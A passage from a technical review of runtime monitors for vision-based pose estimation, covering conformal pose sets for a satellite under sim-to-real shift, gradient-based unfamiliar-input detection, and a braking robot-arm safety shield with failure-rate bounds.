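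The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the 1,000 images would have the same joint probability in any order. Independent images from one source satisfy this condition, but frames from a single video, such as one recorded while approaching a satellite, generally do not because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

The 90% is also an average over images. A system that covered every well-lit image but only half of the badly lit ones would reach 90% if one image in five were badly lit. And the true coverage depends on which calibration images happen to be chosen. A formula in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* implies that it varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points for 200 calibration images and one point for 999.

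### From keypoints to a set of poses

Yang and Pavone apply this procedure to a keypoint network. They convert each heatmap into probabilities, as the runway network does, and take the location q of the peak and its probability p. If y is the true location, the score of an image is

s = largest over keypoints k of pₖ‖yₖ − qₖ‖

Suppose one keypoint has a peak probability of 0.5 and is 2 pixels off, and another has a peak probability of 0.1 and is 30 pixels off. Multiplying each error by its peak probability makes an error count for more when the network was confident. The products are 1 and 3, and the score is the larger one, 3.

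Each keypoint then gets a disk of radius τ/p around its predicted location. With τ = 3, the disks for p = 0.5 and p = 0.1 have radii of 6 and 30 pixels. Because the score is the largest product in the image, all the true keypoints lie inside their disks at the chosen rate. Calibrating each keypoint separately would not ensure this. If each of eleven keypoints were covered 90% of the time and the misses were independent, all eleven would be covered in only 31% of images.

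Because an image's score is its largest product, a single badly placed keypoint determines the score. Enough such images in the calibration set raise τ and enlarge every disk. Penalizing large errors more gently, such as by taking the square root of each product, would not help, because the scores would keep the same ranking and the disks would stay the same.

The pose set contains every pose that projects all the keypoints into their disks. The true pose projects the keypoints to their true locations, so it belongs to the set exactly when every disk contains its true keypoint. The 90% guarantee therefore also applies to the pose.

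Sometimes no pose fits all the disks, so the set of possible poses is empty. At least one disk must then have missed its keypoint, which is a reason to reject the image. Because an empty set cannot contain the true pose, this happens in at most a fraction α of images if exchangeability holds. Rejecting an image for an empty set is much like rejecting it for a large residual in the runway test, except that the tolerance comes from observed errors.

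To give the robot the single pose it needs, Yang and Pavone repeatedly pick three keypoints, draw a random point from each one's disk and solve for the pose. They average the poses that project every keypoint into its disk. If none do, they average poses fitted to random points from all the disks, so the method returns a pose even when no possible pose puts every keypoint in its disk.

They also bound the error of this average by searching for the pose in the set that is farthest from it. A robot could reject any estimate whose bound exceeded its tolerance, as with a protection level. But each bound took about 8 seconds to compute, and when the disks were large, the bound could reach 180°, the largest possible rotation error.

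On LINEMOD Occluded, coverage was generally within five percentage points of the target for all eight objects, at both the 90% and 60% targets. The researchers calibrated on 200 of the 1,214 images and tested on all of them, so a sixth of the test images were almost guaranteed to meet the target. Coverage is also a poor measure of accuracy, because calibration compensates for a poor network by enlarging the sets. The sets for the eggbox contained the true pose about as often as those for other objects, yet the average pose projected the eggbox to within 5 pixels of its true position in fewer than one image in 500.

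### Synthetic calibration on laboratory photographs

SPEED+ is a public collection of images of Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA mission. It has 59,960 synthetic images and 9,531 photographs of a half-scale mockup taken in a darkened laboratory (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021). One robot arm held the mockup and another moved the camera, while tracking equipment measured the pose to within millimetres and a fraction of a degree at close range. In the 6,740 Lightbox photographs, illuminated panels imitated diffuse light reflected from Earth. In the 2,791 Sunlamp photographs, an arc lamp imitated direct sunlight, which causes glare and hard shadows.

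Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada trained a network on synthetic images to find eleven keypoints on Tango (*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, 2026). They calibrated Yang and Pavone's method on other synthetic images and tested it on the photographs. Earlier work on satellites had used synthetic images for both calibration and testing. Here a silent failure means a set that contains some poses but not the true one.

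| Photographs | Target coverage | True pose in set | Empty set | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 90% | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Lightbox | 80% | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| Lightbox | 70% | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| Sunlamp | 90% | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Sunlamp | 80% | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| Sunlamp | 70% | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

The network makes larger errors on photographs than on synthetic images. If its confidence does not fall accordingly, the scores rise and a threshold set using synthetic images is too low. The disks are then too small, but they look no different from valid ones.

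In these silent failures, the stated guarantee fails, but the pose itself may still be usable. At the 70% target, only 1.5% of the Sunlamp sets contained the true pose, yet the average pose had a median position error of 4.8 cm. In the example images, the disks at this target had a median radius below 4 pixels, so a true keypoint could fall outside its disk without the pose being far off.

If a position error of 4.8 cm is acceptable for the task, many of the empty sets were false alarms. Half of the Sunlamp estimates were at least that accurate, and 72.4% of the sets were empty, so at least 22% of the images had both an accurate position estimate and an empty set. A monitor that rejected every empty set would have discarded those estimates.

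Synthetic calibration did meet a 95% target, with coverage of 96.6% on Lightbox and 96.8% on Sunlamp. On Sunlamp, raising the target from 90% to 95% raised coverage by about 31 points. The threshold must have risen sharply, probably because the network fails badly on between 5% and 10% of synthetic images. The 95% threshold would then lie among the scores of those failures, above nearly all the scores from photographs. If so, a better network that failed on only 3% of synthetic images could also fall short of the 95% target on photographs.

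### Making the calibration images look real

Labelled photographs would solve the problem, but none exist for a satellite that nobody has yet approached. Chenni and colleagues instead alter the synthetic calibration images to look like photographs. A translation network changes the textures and lighting but keeps the satellite's outline and position, so the synthetic pose label remains correct. The researchers compute the scores on the translated images and use those scores to set τ, without changing the pose network.

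They tried two translation networks. CycleGAN learns from unpaired collections of synthetic images and photographs, and must be able to convert each translated image back to its original, which discourages it from moving things. DUNIT also detects the object and translates it separately from the background. In the published table, coverage with the two networks never differed by more than half a percentage point. The figures below are for CycleGAN. The last column gives the median position error, with the value for synthetic calibration in brackets.

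| Photographs | Target coverage | True pose in set | Empty set | Silent failure | Median position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 90% | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 11.8 cm (2.6 cm) |
| Lightbox | 70% | 92.1% | 6.5% | 1.3% | 3.3 cm (2.8 cm) |
| Sunlamp | 90% | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 11.8 cm (4.2 cm) |
| Sunlamp | 70% | 87.9% | 9.0% | 3.1% | 4.9 cm (4.8 cm) |

Silent failures never exceeded 3.3% with either translation network at any of the three targets, but at the 90% target this required much larger disks. In the example images, their median radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The average pose comes from random points inside these disks, so its position error roughly tripled on Sunlamp and more than quadrupled on Lightbox. An engineer could avoid this loss of accuracy by sending the robot an ordinary PnP pose and using the set only as a check.

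At the 70% target, the disks in the examples had a median radius of 26 to 29 pixels, and the average pose was nearly as accurate as with synthetic calibration. Coverage barely fell, because most photographs had small errors and a few had errors too large for any of the disks. On Lightbox, the smaller disks also improved monitoring by turning some silent failures into empty sets, since misplaced keypoints are less likely to fit a common pose when the disks are small. Chenni and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate α. An operator who follows this advice and sets a 70% target gets about 90% coverage, so the target has to be tuned by experiment.

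The exception at 95% required much larger disks. The pose network and test photographs are the same in every experiment, so coverage depends only on τ. Synthetic calibration at 95% covered more photographs than translated calibration did at 90%, so its disks must have been larger than the translated disks at 90%, and therefore at least about eight times as wide as the synthetic disks at 90%. Translated calibration fell slightly short of the 95% target, with coverage of 94.5% and 93.7% using CycleGAN.

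### A bound that nobody can check in flight

If the translated images produced exactly the same distribution of scores as the photographs, the guarantee would hold again. Otherwise, the loss of coverage depends on how far apart the two distributions are. Let P be the distribution of scores on calibration images and Q the distribution on the images the system meets. The total variation distance d between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. One such event is a score of τ or less. Its probability is at least 1 − α under P, so under Q

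coverage ≥ 1 − α − d

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general version and point out the advantage of comparing scores instead of data. A computer could probably tell every synthetic image from every photograph, so the distance between the two kinds of image would be 1, the maximum. But the scores can still be similar if the network makes errors of similar size on both.

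In the published results, 80% of synthetic scores were below the threshold for the 80% target, compared with 10.6% of scores on Sunlamp photographs, so d was at least 0.69. For a 90% target, the bound could therefore guarantee at most 21% coverage, although measured coverage was 66%.

Translation reduces the distance d but does not eliminate it. About 70% of the translated Lightbox scores were below the threshold for the 70% target, compared with 92.1% of the scores on photographs, so d was still at least 0.22. At a 90% target, the bound would guarantee at most 68% coverage. Measured coverage was much higher because the translated images happened to be harder for the network than the photographs they imitate. Chenni and colleagues suggest that the Sunlamp translations wash out parts of the satellite and hide some keypoints. With another satellite or translation network, the photographs could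 be harder than the translated images, and coverage could fall below the target.

A spacecraft cannot measure d during its approach, because an image's score depends on the true keypoint locations, which the spacecraft doesn't know. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, add that total variation is impractical to estimate from samples alone. They offer bounds on the loss of coverage, averaged over all coverage targets. One of these bounds needs no labels from the new conditions. It works for classifiers, where the true class is on a known list and its score must lie between the lowest and highest scores on that list. Keypoints can be anywhere in the image, so their scores range from zero at the predicted locations to very large values at the far edge. The bound would probably be too loose to use for a pose network.

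### From the laboratory to orbit

The photographs in these tests show a mockup. Park and colleagues call such images a "weaker surrogate" for photographs taken in space. Park and D'Amico (2024) note in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* that the mockup's materials and surfaces differ from those of the real satellite.

Park and D'Amico (2023), in *Robust multi-task learning and online refinement for spacecraft pose estimation*, trained a network on synthetic images and tested it on 25 flight photographs of Tango from the PRISMA mission. The mean rotation error was 5.2°, compared with 6.5° on Lightbox and 11.1° on Sunlamp. But their combined error scores imply that the position error averaged about an eighth of the distance to the satellite, compared with 3% on Lightbox and 4% on Sunlamp. Distance may explain part of the larger position error, since the same figures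 suggest that the flight photographs were taken from roughly 13 metres, while SPEED+ stops at 10. A threshold high enough for the laboratory photographs could therefore still be too low in orbit.

The translation networks also had an unusual advantage, because they learned the look of each set from unlabelled photographs that were also test images. A real mission might have only mockup photographs before launch, and coverage could fall again under lighting that those photographs don't include. The researchers could test this with existing images by calibrating on translations into the Lightbox style and testing on Sunlamp.

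Chenni and colleagues tested a single pose network and evaluated each image separately. During a real approach, silent failures would tend to occur in consecutive images, as the false alarms did in the runway test, so a navigation filter might follow a consistent but wrong pose.

### Adapting the network to the new images

Much of the research on spacecraft aims to make the network accurate on the new images, so that fewer need to be rejected. Park and D'Amico's 2023 network, which estimates pose and marks which pixels belong to the satellite, can adjust itself during the approach. The adjustment changes only the scaling and shifting factors in some layers, to push each pixel's probability of belonging to the satellite towards zero or one. It needs no pose labels and no synthetic images on board. After 1,024 photographs, the mean rotation error fell from 6.5° to 5.6° on Lightbox and from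 11.1° to 9.6° on Sunlamp. The gains are modest, and the method rewards a confident outline whether or not it is correct.

Other methods use more information from the new domain. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Object Pose Estimation with Contrastive Alignment*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) matched features between synthetic images and unlabelled photographs that appear to show similar poses, and reached rotation errors of 3.5° on Lightbox and 5.8° on Sunlamp. Park and D'Amico (2024) object that such methods need the synthetic and target images together, whereas photographs of the target become available only at the rendezvous, when satellite computers are too limited for full retraining. They prefer to make the network robust before launch by training it on heavily altered synthetic images. The resulting network takes at most 40 milliseconds per image on a small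 computer similar to those on some satellites. Once the navigation filter has settled, its pose estimates can serve as labels for further training in orbit.

Translated calibration also needs photographs of the target, so the objection about timing applies to it as well. But the pose network stays fixed, and the calibration produces only the threshold τ. Engineers on the ground could train the translator on the first photographs sent back and transmit the new threshold.

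*Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap* (Singh, Chenni and colleagues, 2025) found that networks trained with 5% of the available labelled photographs matched or beat networks trained with larger shares. In these tests, the researchers cropped each image using the satellite's known position, which a spacecraft would have to find for itself. Five per cent of the Lightbox set is 337 photographs. A separate set of that size would also be enough to calibrate τ directly, without translation, and the guarantee would be valid for further photographs from the same source.

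Adaptation lowers the average error but doesn't identify the images on which the network is still wrong, so an adapted network still needs a monitor. Combining adaptation with a monitor is awkward because adaptation changes both the peak probabilities and the keypoint errors used to calculate the score. A network that keeps adapting during the approach would need a new threshold τ after each update, and a threshold set before launch would lose its guarantee at the first update.

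## Robots working beside people: gradient-based detection with a fallback

A conformal threshold can fail on images unlike those used to set it, so a robot that relies on one also needs a way to detect unfamiliar images. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a robot arm working beside a person. Here, a pose is the 3D positions of 13 joints in the person's body. Conformal sets bound where each joint could be over the next fraction of a second, and the arm brakes if it might reach one of these sets. A monitor based on the networks' gradients rejects unfamiliar inputs.

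### Weights that training leaves free

Gradient-based detection works on an already trained network. Training tightly constrains some combinations of weights and leaves others almost free. If changing the free combinations would change the output for a new image, the training data did not determine that output, so the image counts as unfamiliar. Sharma, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient out-of-distribution detection for reliable deployment of DNNs*, call this functional uncertainty.

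Let J(x) hold the slope of the network's output with respect to each weight for an image x. A small change δ in the weights then changes the output by about J(x)δ. The method gives the weights a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values and calculates how much the output would vary:

variance ≈ J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

Σ = (G + I/ε²)⁻¹

G = J(x₁)ᵀJ(x₁) + … + J(x_M)ᵀJ(x_M)

The sum G runs over the M training images, and ε is the standard deviation assumed for each weight before training. This version is for a network with one output, trained on squared error with a noise variance of one. For several outputs, the score is the sum of their variances.

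Suppose a toy model estimates a drone's heading as w₁a + w₂b, where a is the slope of the floor's edge in the image and b is the slope of a cable on the ceiling. In 100 training images, a is 1 or −1, and b is always 0 because the corridor has no cable. The estimate's derivatives with respect to the weights are J = (a, b), so G has 100 as its first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. With ε = 1, the variance is 1/101 for w₁ but still 1 for w₂.

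| New image | a | b | Output variance | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training images | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| With a cable | 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1 |
| With a much steeper floor edge | 10 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

The cable raises the variance a hundredfold. It would do so even if w₂ were zero, in which case the cable would not affect the heading and rejecting the image would be a false alarm. The simplified score measures only the part of J that lies outside the trained directions. It misses the steep floor edge because it treats w₁ as exactly known.

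The predictions of an ensemble of linear models would differ along the same untrained direction. The formula therefore calculates from one network roughly what an ensemble estimates by training several.

### Storing a few directions instead of a huge matrix

Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, use this variance, apart from constant factors, as a score called SCOD. Their aircraft network has 11.2 million weights, so Σ would have about 125 trillion entries and fill 500 terabytes. Fortunately, the eigenvalues of G fall off quickly, which means that the training images constrain only a small number of directions strongly. If the columns of U are the k most constrained directions, the simplified score is

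‖J(x)‖² − ‖J(x)U‖²

SCOD also weights each direction by λ/(λ + 1/ε²), where λ is its eigenvalue in G. The weight is close to one for strongly constrained directions. Leaving out the weaker directions can only raise the score, so the approximation is conservative.

To find U, SCOD multiplies each training image's contribution to G by random matrices and adds up the much smaller results. This running total, called the sketch, preserves enough of G to recover the leading directions, so SCOD never has to store G. For the aircraft network, one pass over 30,000 images took less than 30 minutes and produced seven directions.

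Storing those k directions still takes k numbers per weight. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, find the directions one at a time with the Lanczos algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by G. They compress each direction to s numbers before storing it, using a random transform that roughly preserves lengths and angles. With 11.2 million weights, 100 uncompressed directions would take 1.1 billion numbers. Compressed to s = 10,000 numbers each, they take one million, plus about one number per weight for the transform. Thumm and colleagues use this score.

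### Taxiing aircraft and rotated digits

Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on TaxiNet, a network that uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway centreline. The training images came from a flight simulator set to a clear morning. The unfamiliar images showed cloudy weather, afternoons and evenings. In another test, a network estimated the angle of a handwritten 2, and the unfamiliar images showed other digits, or 2s at angles outside the training range.

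| Method | AUROC, taxiing | Time per image, taxiing | AUROC, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOD | 0.995 | 18.1 ms | 0.909 |
| SCOD on the last layers only | 1.000 | 7.3 ms | 0.952 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 1.000 | 30.8 ms | 0.788 |
| Local ensembles | 0.842 | 13.9 ms | 0.677 |
| Laplace approximation with sampled weights | 0.994 | 106.8 ms | 0.779 |

Local ensembles, an earlier method, uses the simplified score but estimates the directions differently. Restricting SCOD to the last layers made it faster and more accurate, perhaps because early layers detect generic patterns that occur in most images.

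The speed advantage over the ensemble may be smaller than it looks. One ordinary pass through TaxiNet took 2.1 milliseconds, so five passes should take about 11 milliseconds, not 31. The perfect scores may also reflect an easy test, since evening images differ so much in brightness that a far simpler check might have detected them.

A more useful experiment tested whether SCOD could identify wrong estimates. The images were from clear mornings and afternoons, and the researchers counted an estimate as wrong if its error exceeded a fixed limit. SCOD again did about as well as the ensemble and better than the other methods, judging by a chart without printed values. However, afternoon shadows were both unfamiliar and a likely cause of the errors, so the test does not show whether SCOD would catch errors on ordinary morning images.

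Gradient-based scores can also fail badly. Miani and colleagues tested several on image classifiers, with a memory limit of three numbers per weight. For a network trained on faces, their own score distinguished photographs of food from faces with an AUROC of 0.95. For a CIFAR-10 network shown CIFAR-100 photographs, the AUROC was only 0.54. A small network trained on handwritten digits usually gave pictures of clothes lower scores than digits. Its AUROC was 0.26, compared with 0.94 for an ensemble.

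The ranking may reverse because the score stays close to ‖J(x)‖², the output's overall sensitivity to the weights, when U contains few directions. If the output is less sensitive on unfamiliar images, they then score lower than familiar ones. Sensitivity may drop because the slopes for the last layer's weights are the features entering that layer, and Kang and colleagues found that features tend to shrink on unfamiliar inputs.

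Noisy training labels also leave the weights uncertain, so high variance does not always mean that an input is unfamiliar. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) adapts similar approximations to separate the effect of noise from that of scarce training data near the input.

### From two cameras to a braking arm

In Thumm and colleagues' system, a network locates the 13 joints in images from two cameras and predicts a covariance for each location. Triangulation converts each pair of image locations into a 3D position and propagates their covariances to it. A second network uses the last 50 poses (two seconds at 25 frames per second) to predict the next ten (0.4 seconds), again with covariances.

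The system then draws a sphere around each predicted joint. The radius is the predicted standard deviation in the most uncertain direction, multiplied by a conformal threshold. For example, a standard deviation of 3 cm and a threshold of 7 give a radius of 21 cm. Each of the 13 joints has its own threshold at each of the ten steps, calibrated so that the sphere contains the true position 99.99% of the time. On the test recordings, the spheres missed 0.016% of joint positions instead of the intended 0.01%. A small mismatch is unsurprising because the calibration data came from one person and the test data from another.

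The last component, SARA shield, decides whether the arm may move. Every few milliseconds it does the following:

1. It plans one more step of the intended movement, followed by braking to a complete stop.
2. It calculates the space that the arm would sweep through until it stopped.
3. It calculates the space that the person could occupy in that time, by joining the spheres of neighbouring joints and adding the thickness of the body part.
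4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it brakes as planned in the last check that succeeded.

The arm starts at rest and never takes a step without a verified way to stop, so by induction it can always stop in time, provided the person stays inside the predicted space. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) adds that the arm brakes along its intended path, so it does not move anywhere unplanned while braking.

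Shields of this kind usually assume worst-case human movement. The standard ISO 13855 allows for movement at 2 metres per second in any direction, which adds 80 cm to a sphere's radius after 0.4 seconds. The learned spheres had a median volume of 0.090 cubic metres, 7.6 times smaller than the 0.686 under the standard's model. This reduces the radius from about 55 to 28 cm, so the arm can work about 27 cm closer to the person before it has to brake, a useful gain but less dramatic than the ratio of volumes.

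### After a rejection

The monitor scores both the camera image and the sequence of 50 poses. Its thresholds reject about 10% of the calibration inputs. If one rejected image made the next 50 pose histories unusable, the arm would hardly ever move. Even if only 5% of images were rejected, independently of one another, 92.3% of the histories would contain a rejected image.

When the system discards a pose, it substitutes one it predicted earlier. If glare spoils frame 100, for example, the system discards the pose from that image and uses the one it predicted at frame 99. It also keeps checking the arm's movements against the rest of the prediction from frame 99. It accepts a new motion prediction only when the last three poses have all come from images and the pose sequence passes its own check. If frames 101, 102 and 103 are clear and the sequence passes, that happens at frame 103. This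 keeps the system from repeatedly predicting the person's movement from its own predictions.

The old prediction covers only ten frames. By frame 102, seven remain, or 0.28 seconds. If glare lasts for ten frames, the shield has no valid prediction left to check against, so it should stop the arm.

Thumm and colleagues compared this rule with a stricter one that required all 50 poses to come from images. The share of time steps without enough valid poses fell from 16.57% under the stricter rule to 12.63%, a reduction of 24%. The average error of the predicted joints rose by 1.9%, from 54.1 to 55.2 mm. The 24% reduction was measured on recorded movements in the Human3.6M collection, with no robot involved, although the paper's introduction describes it as 24% fewer interruptions in real-world operation.

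The improvement is modest because rejections tend to come in runs. If they were scattered, far more than 16.57% of the 50-pose histories would have contained a rejection. A substitute prediction can fill in for an isolated bad frame, but not for a long run of them. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal guarantee does not cover reused predictions.

The monitor is also slow. The full calculation took a median of 66 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, longer than the 40 milliseconds between frames. The two familiarity scores accounted for 45 of those milliseconds. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 cm in 66 milliseconds. The researchers leave real-time guarantees to future work.

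### When stopping is not safe

A stationary arm is usually harmless, but a drone that loses its position estimate over a busy road cannot simply land. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore have the controller plan, at each step, both the normal movement and a fallback that reaches a safe region without using the network's estimates. In a simulated road crossing, the drone slowed down near the road and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the failure had to land the drone on the road.

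They also simulated a taxiing aircraft whose network was trained on clear mornings and tested in rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. An auto-encoder scored how familiar each input was, and they set the rejection threshold using 100 calibration runs. Each run contributed one data point, taken when the network's error first exceeded the permitted limit, so that similar neighbouring frames were not treated as independent evidence. With a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in testing, and over 80% of the runs that ended in braking would have failed without it. Unlike the robot arm, which can resume after three good poses, this controller cannot return to normal operation after a rejection.

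Rejected images can also help to improve the network. *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a satellite pose network trained on 300 images with a plain space background, then shown images with Earth in the background, lens flare and faulty pixels. Retraining on the images with the highest SCOD scores improved the network more than retraining on the same number of random images. When the selection method also avoided similar images, labelling about half of the images worked as well as labelling all of them. This suggests that SCOD can find images that are useful for retraining a pose network, although the experiment did not test rejection.

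### Bounding a rare failure with little data

The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a to e, partly by their average rate of dangerous failures. Robots that work beside people commonly need level d, which requires a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in a million hours.

Testing the failure rate directly would take far too long. If the true rate is r failures per hour, the probability of seeing no failure in T hours is exp(−rT). To show with 99.999% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, this probability has to be at most 0.00001 when r = 10⁻⁶. That requires T = ln(100,000)/10⁻⁶, or about 11.5 million hours without a failure, which would take one robot running continuously about 1,300 years.

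Thumm and colleagues instead divide a dangerous failure into two events. First, the person must leave the predicted spheres, which they call a prediction failure F. Second, the arm must touch the person during a movement that the shield had approved, which is the dangerous failure D. With 900,000 checks an hour, one every 4 milliseconds,

rate = 900,000 × P(F) × P(D | F)

The researchers estimated P(F) from recordings of a test person. Consecutive 50-pose histories share 49 poses, so they reduced the sample size to allow for the overlap. The resulting upper limit on P(F) was 1.3%.

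To estimate P(D | F), they placed each of the 436 failed predictions at random positions and angles around a simulated arm, at random moments in a recorded pick-and-place task. In 265 billion placements, the arm touched the person four times. At the required confidence, four observed contacts give an upper limit of about 21.5 on the expected number. Dividing that by 265 billion gives an upper limit on P(D | F) of 8.1×10⁻¹¹. Multiplying the three numbers gives 9.5×10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Each limit holds with 99.9995% confidence, so both hold with 99.999% confidence.

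The simulation is equivalent to about 23 million hours of work. It is efficient because it skips the moments when the prediction is correct and the arm cannot touch the person, which are the vast majority.

The same calculation shows what the smaller spheres cost.

| How the system sets the spheres | Median volume | Simulated contacts | Bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement at up to 2 m/s, as in ISO 13855 | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 1.6×10⁻⁷ |
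| One conformal threshold for all joints and steps | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 1.9×10⁻⁸ |
| Separate conformal thresholds | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 9.5×10⁻⁷ |
| Gaussian formula without calibration | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6×10⁻² |

Without calibration, the bound allows a dangerous failure about every 62 hours. The single threshold gives the lowest bound because it covers all the joints at once, as the satellite method does with its keypoints. But its largest spheres are bigger than the standard's, so the arm would sometimes have to keep even further away.

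### The assumptions behind the bound

The 265 billion placements reuse each of the 436 failed predictions about 600 million times. This gives a very precise estimate of how often those failures would lead to contact, but no information about kinds of failure that never occurred in the recordings. If a stumble or a dropped tool produced a much larger prediction error, P(D | F) could be far higher. The stated confidence does not account for this possibility because it covers only chance in the sampling.

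The researchers also removed every test movement in which a body part exceeded 2 metres per second, because the ISO model assumes that no body part moves faster than that. This makes the comparison with the standard fair, but it excludes fast movements such as lunges, which are probably the hardest to predict. The calculation also assumes that exactly one person is in view throughout.

The bound depends just as much on how long a person is in the arm's path. The simulation placed the person at random within 10 metres of the arm, which put them in its path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If risk grows in proportion to this time, 30 minutes an hour would raise the bound to about 1.2×10⁻⁵, well outside performance level d. Even eight extra seconds an hour would push it above 10⁻⁶. With more simulation, the bound would fall towards 1.8×10⁻⁷ if contacts continued at the same rate, but 30 minutes of exposure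 an hour would still put it outside level d.

The familiarity monitor barely changed the bound, which was 9.48×10⁻⁷ without it and 9.50×10⁻⁷ with it. It removed 2 of the 436 failures. All the recordings come from the same laboratory, so they probably contain few unfamiliar inputs. Almost all of the system's prediction failures on these recordings were silent failures on familiar movements.

Separate tests of the monitor were too easy to show how it would perform in a factory. Its AUROC was 0.998 for distinguishing people from tigers, and 0.986 for distinguishing normal movements from the same movements with their frames shuffled. Tests with welding smoke, reflective clothing or a partly hidden worker would be more realistic.

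In the trial with a real robot arm, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it, but the researchers do not report the number of attempts. The trial used a single depth camera instead of the two ordinary cameras used for the Human3.6M results, so the calculated bound does not apply to it directly.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Thumm and colleagues call their bound necessary but not sufficient for performance level d. Besides a low enough failure rate, the standard requires a safety system to have a suitable hardware architecture, the ability to detect its own faults, protection against one cause disabling several parts together, and measures against design and software errors. Like the integrity risk calculated for a landing system, the bound depends on a model of what can go wrong, and this model includes only prediction errors.

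Their system has a single processing channel with no backup hardware, so it cannot meet the fault-tolerant Category 3 architecture on its own. If the camera software froze and kept delivering the last image, the pose network would find a person standing still. The monitor would probably accept both the familiar image and the motionless pose sequence, and the shield could approve a movement towards someone who had since stepped forward. Checking that each image has a new timestamp would catch some such faults. An independent sensor, such as a laser scanner that stops the arm when anyone comes too close, would protect against more of them, but it could also bring back some of the interruptions that the smaller spheres avoid.

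## What the methods cost, catch and miss

Any monitor that judges one image at a time can miss a frozen camera image. Which other faults a monitor misses depends on the evidence it uses. The catches and misses in this table are based on only a few experiments per method, or on an analysis of how the method works.

| Method | Evidence | Retraining | Passes per image | Extra data | Typical catch | Typical miss |
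|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion thresholding | Eigenvalues of the matrix A | Only if the network does not yet output A | 1 | None | Blacked-out parts of the image | Unfamiliar images that enlarge the outputs |
| Likelihood-based uncertainty | Width of the predicted distribution | Yes, or an added head | 1 | Labelled images to correct the width | A mug with its handle hidden | Fog that was absent from training |
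| Dropout | Spread of repeated predictions | None if training used dropout | 30 to 100, sometimes of the last layers only | None | Some unfamiliar places | Images that shrink the features |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between networks | Two to ten networks | One per network | None, but varied training data may help | Bad object poses before a grasp | Errors that the networks share |
| Meta Pose | Keypoint geometry and confidence | None | 1 | Labelled failures | Large errors on half-hidden objects | Keypoints that agree on a wrong pose |
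| Runway residual test | Keypoint misfit relative to predicted errors | Yes, to predict standard deviations | 1 | Runway coordinates | One badly placed corner | A parallel runway |
| Conformal pose sets | Scores on calibration images | None | 1 | Labelled images from the conditions of use | Keypoints that fit no pose | Conditions unlike the calibration images |
| SCOD and similar scores | Gradients of the output | None | 1, plus gradient calculations | One run through the training images | Clouds and evening light | Images on which the output is insensitive to the weights |

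The heads that Klushyn and colleagues added increased computation by only 4–16%, with the smallest increases on the largest models. Getting the calibration data right is a bigger problem, in space and elsewhere. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (2025) reports that keypoint regions calibrated on synthetic images of household objects contained the true keypoints slightly more often than the target at 90% and less often at 60%.

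An input can also be unfamiliar to the network yet within the conditions the system was designed for. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a network that reads traffic signs for a European car. A Chinese sign is outside those conditions, while a rare European sign is within them but may be missing from what the network learned. A familiarity score could detect the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but it would probably miss a common sign that the network misreads.

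### Comparing monitors at the same kept fraction

Any useful monitor can lower the average error by rejecting more images, so comparing two monitors that keep different fractions of the images can favour either one. In an invented example, a pose network is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images. Fifty of those 100 images show mud on the lens, and the other 50 show sharp bends. Monitor A detects mud and otherwise rejects images at random. Monitor B responds to both mud and bends, but less reliably than A responds to mud.

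| Kept fraction | Failures caught by A | Failures caught by B | Wrong among kept, A | Wrong among kept, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48 | 30 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 90% | 51 | 55 | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 56 | 85 | 5.5% | 1.9% |

A is better for a car that can lose only 5% of its estimates, and B is better for one that can lose 10% or more. Testing A with 80% of estimates kept and B with 95% kept would make A look better, while swapping those rates would make B look almost three times as good.

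The area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) is a common summary of the whole curve. The experimenter removes images in order of their scores and plots the error of the remainder, then repeats this in order of the true errors. AUSE is the area between the two curves, usually divided by the initial error, so zero means a perfect ranking. *GeoCond* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) calculates it up to the removal of 90% of the data. Few robots could work with the remaining 10%, so a monitor might get a better AUSE because of a part of the curve that few robots would use. If two monitors' curves cross, the experimenter has to compare them at the fraction of images that the robot needs to keep.

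### Head-to-head studies

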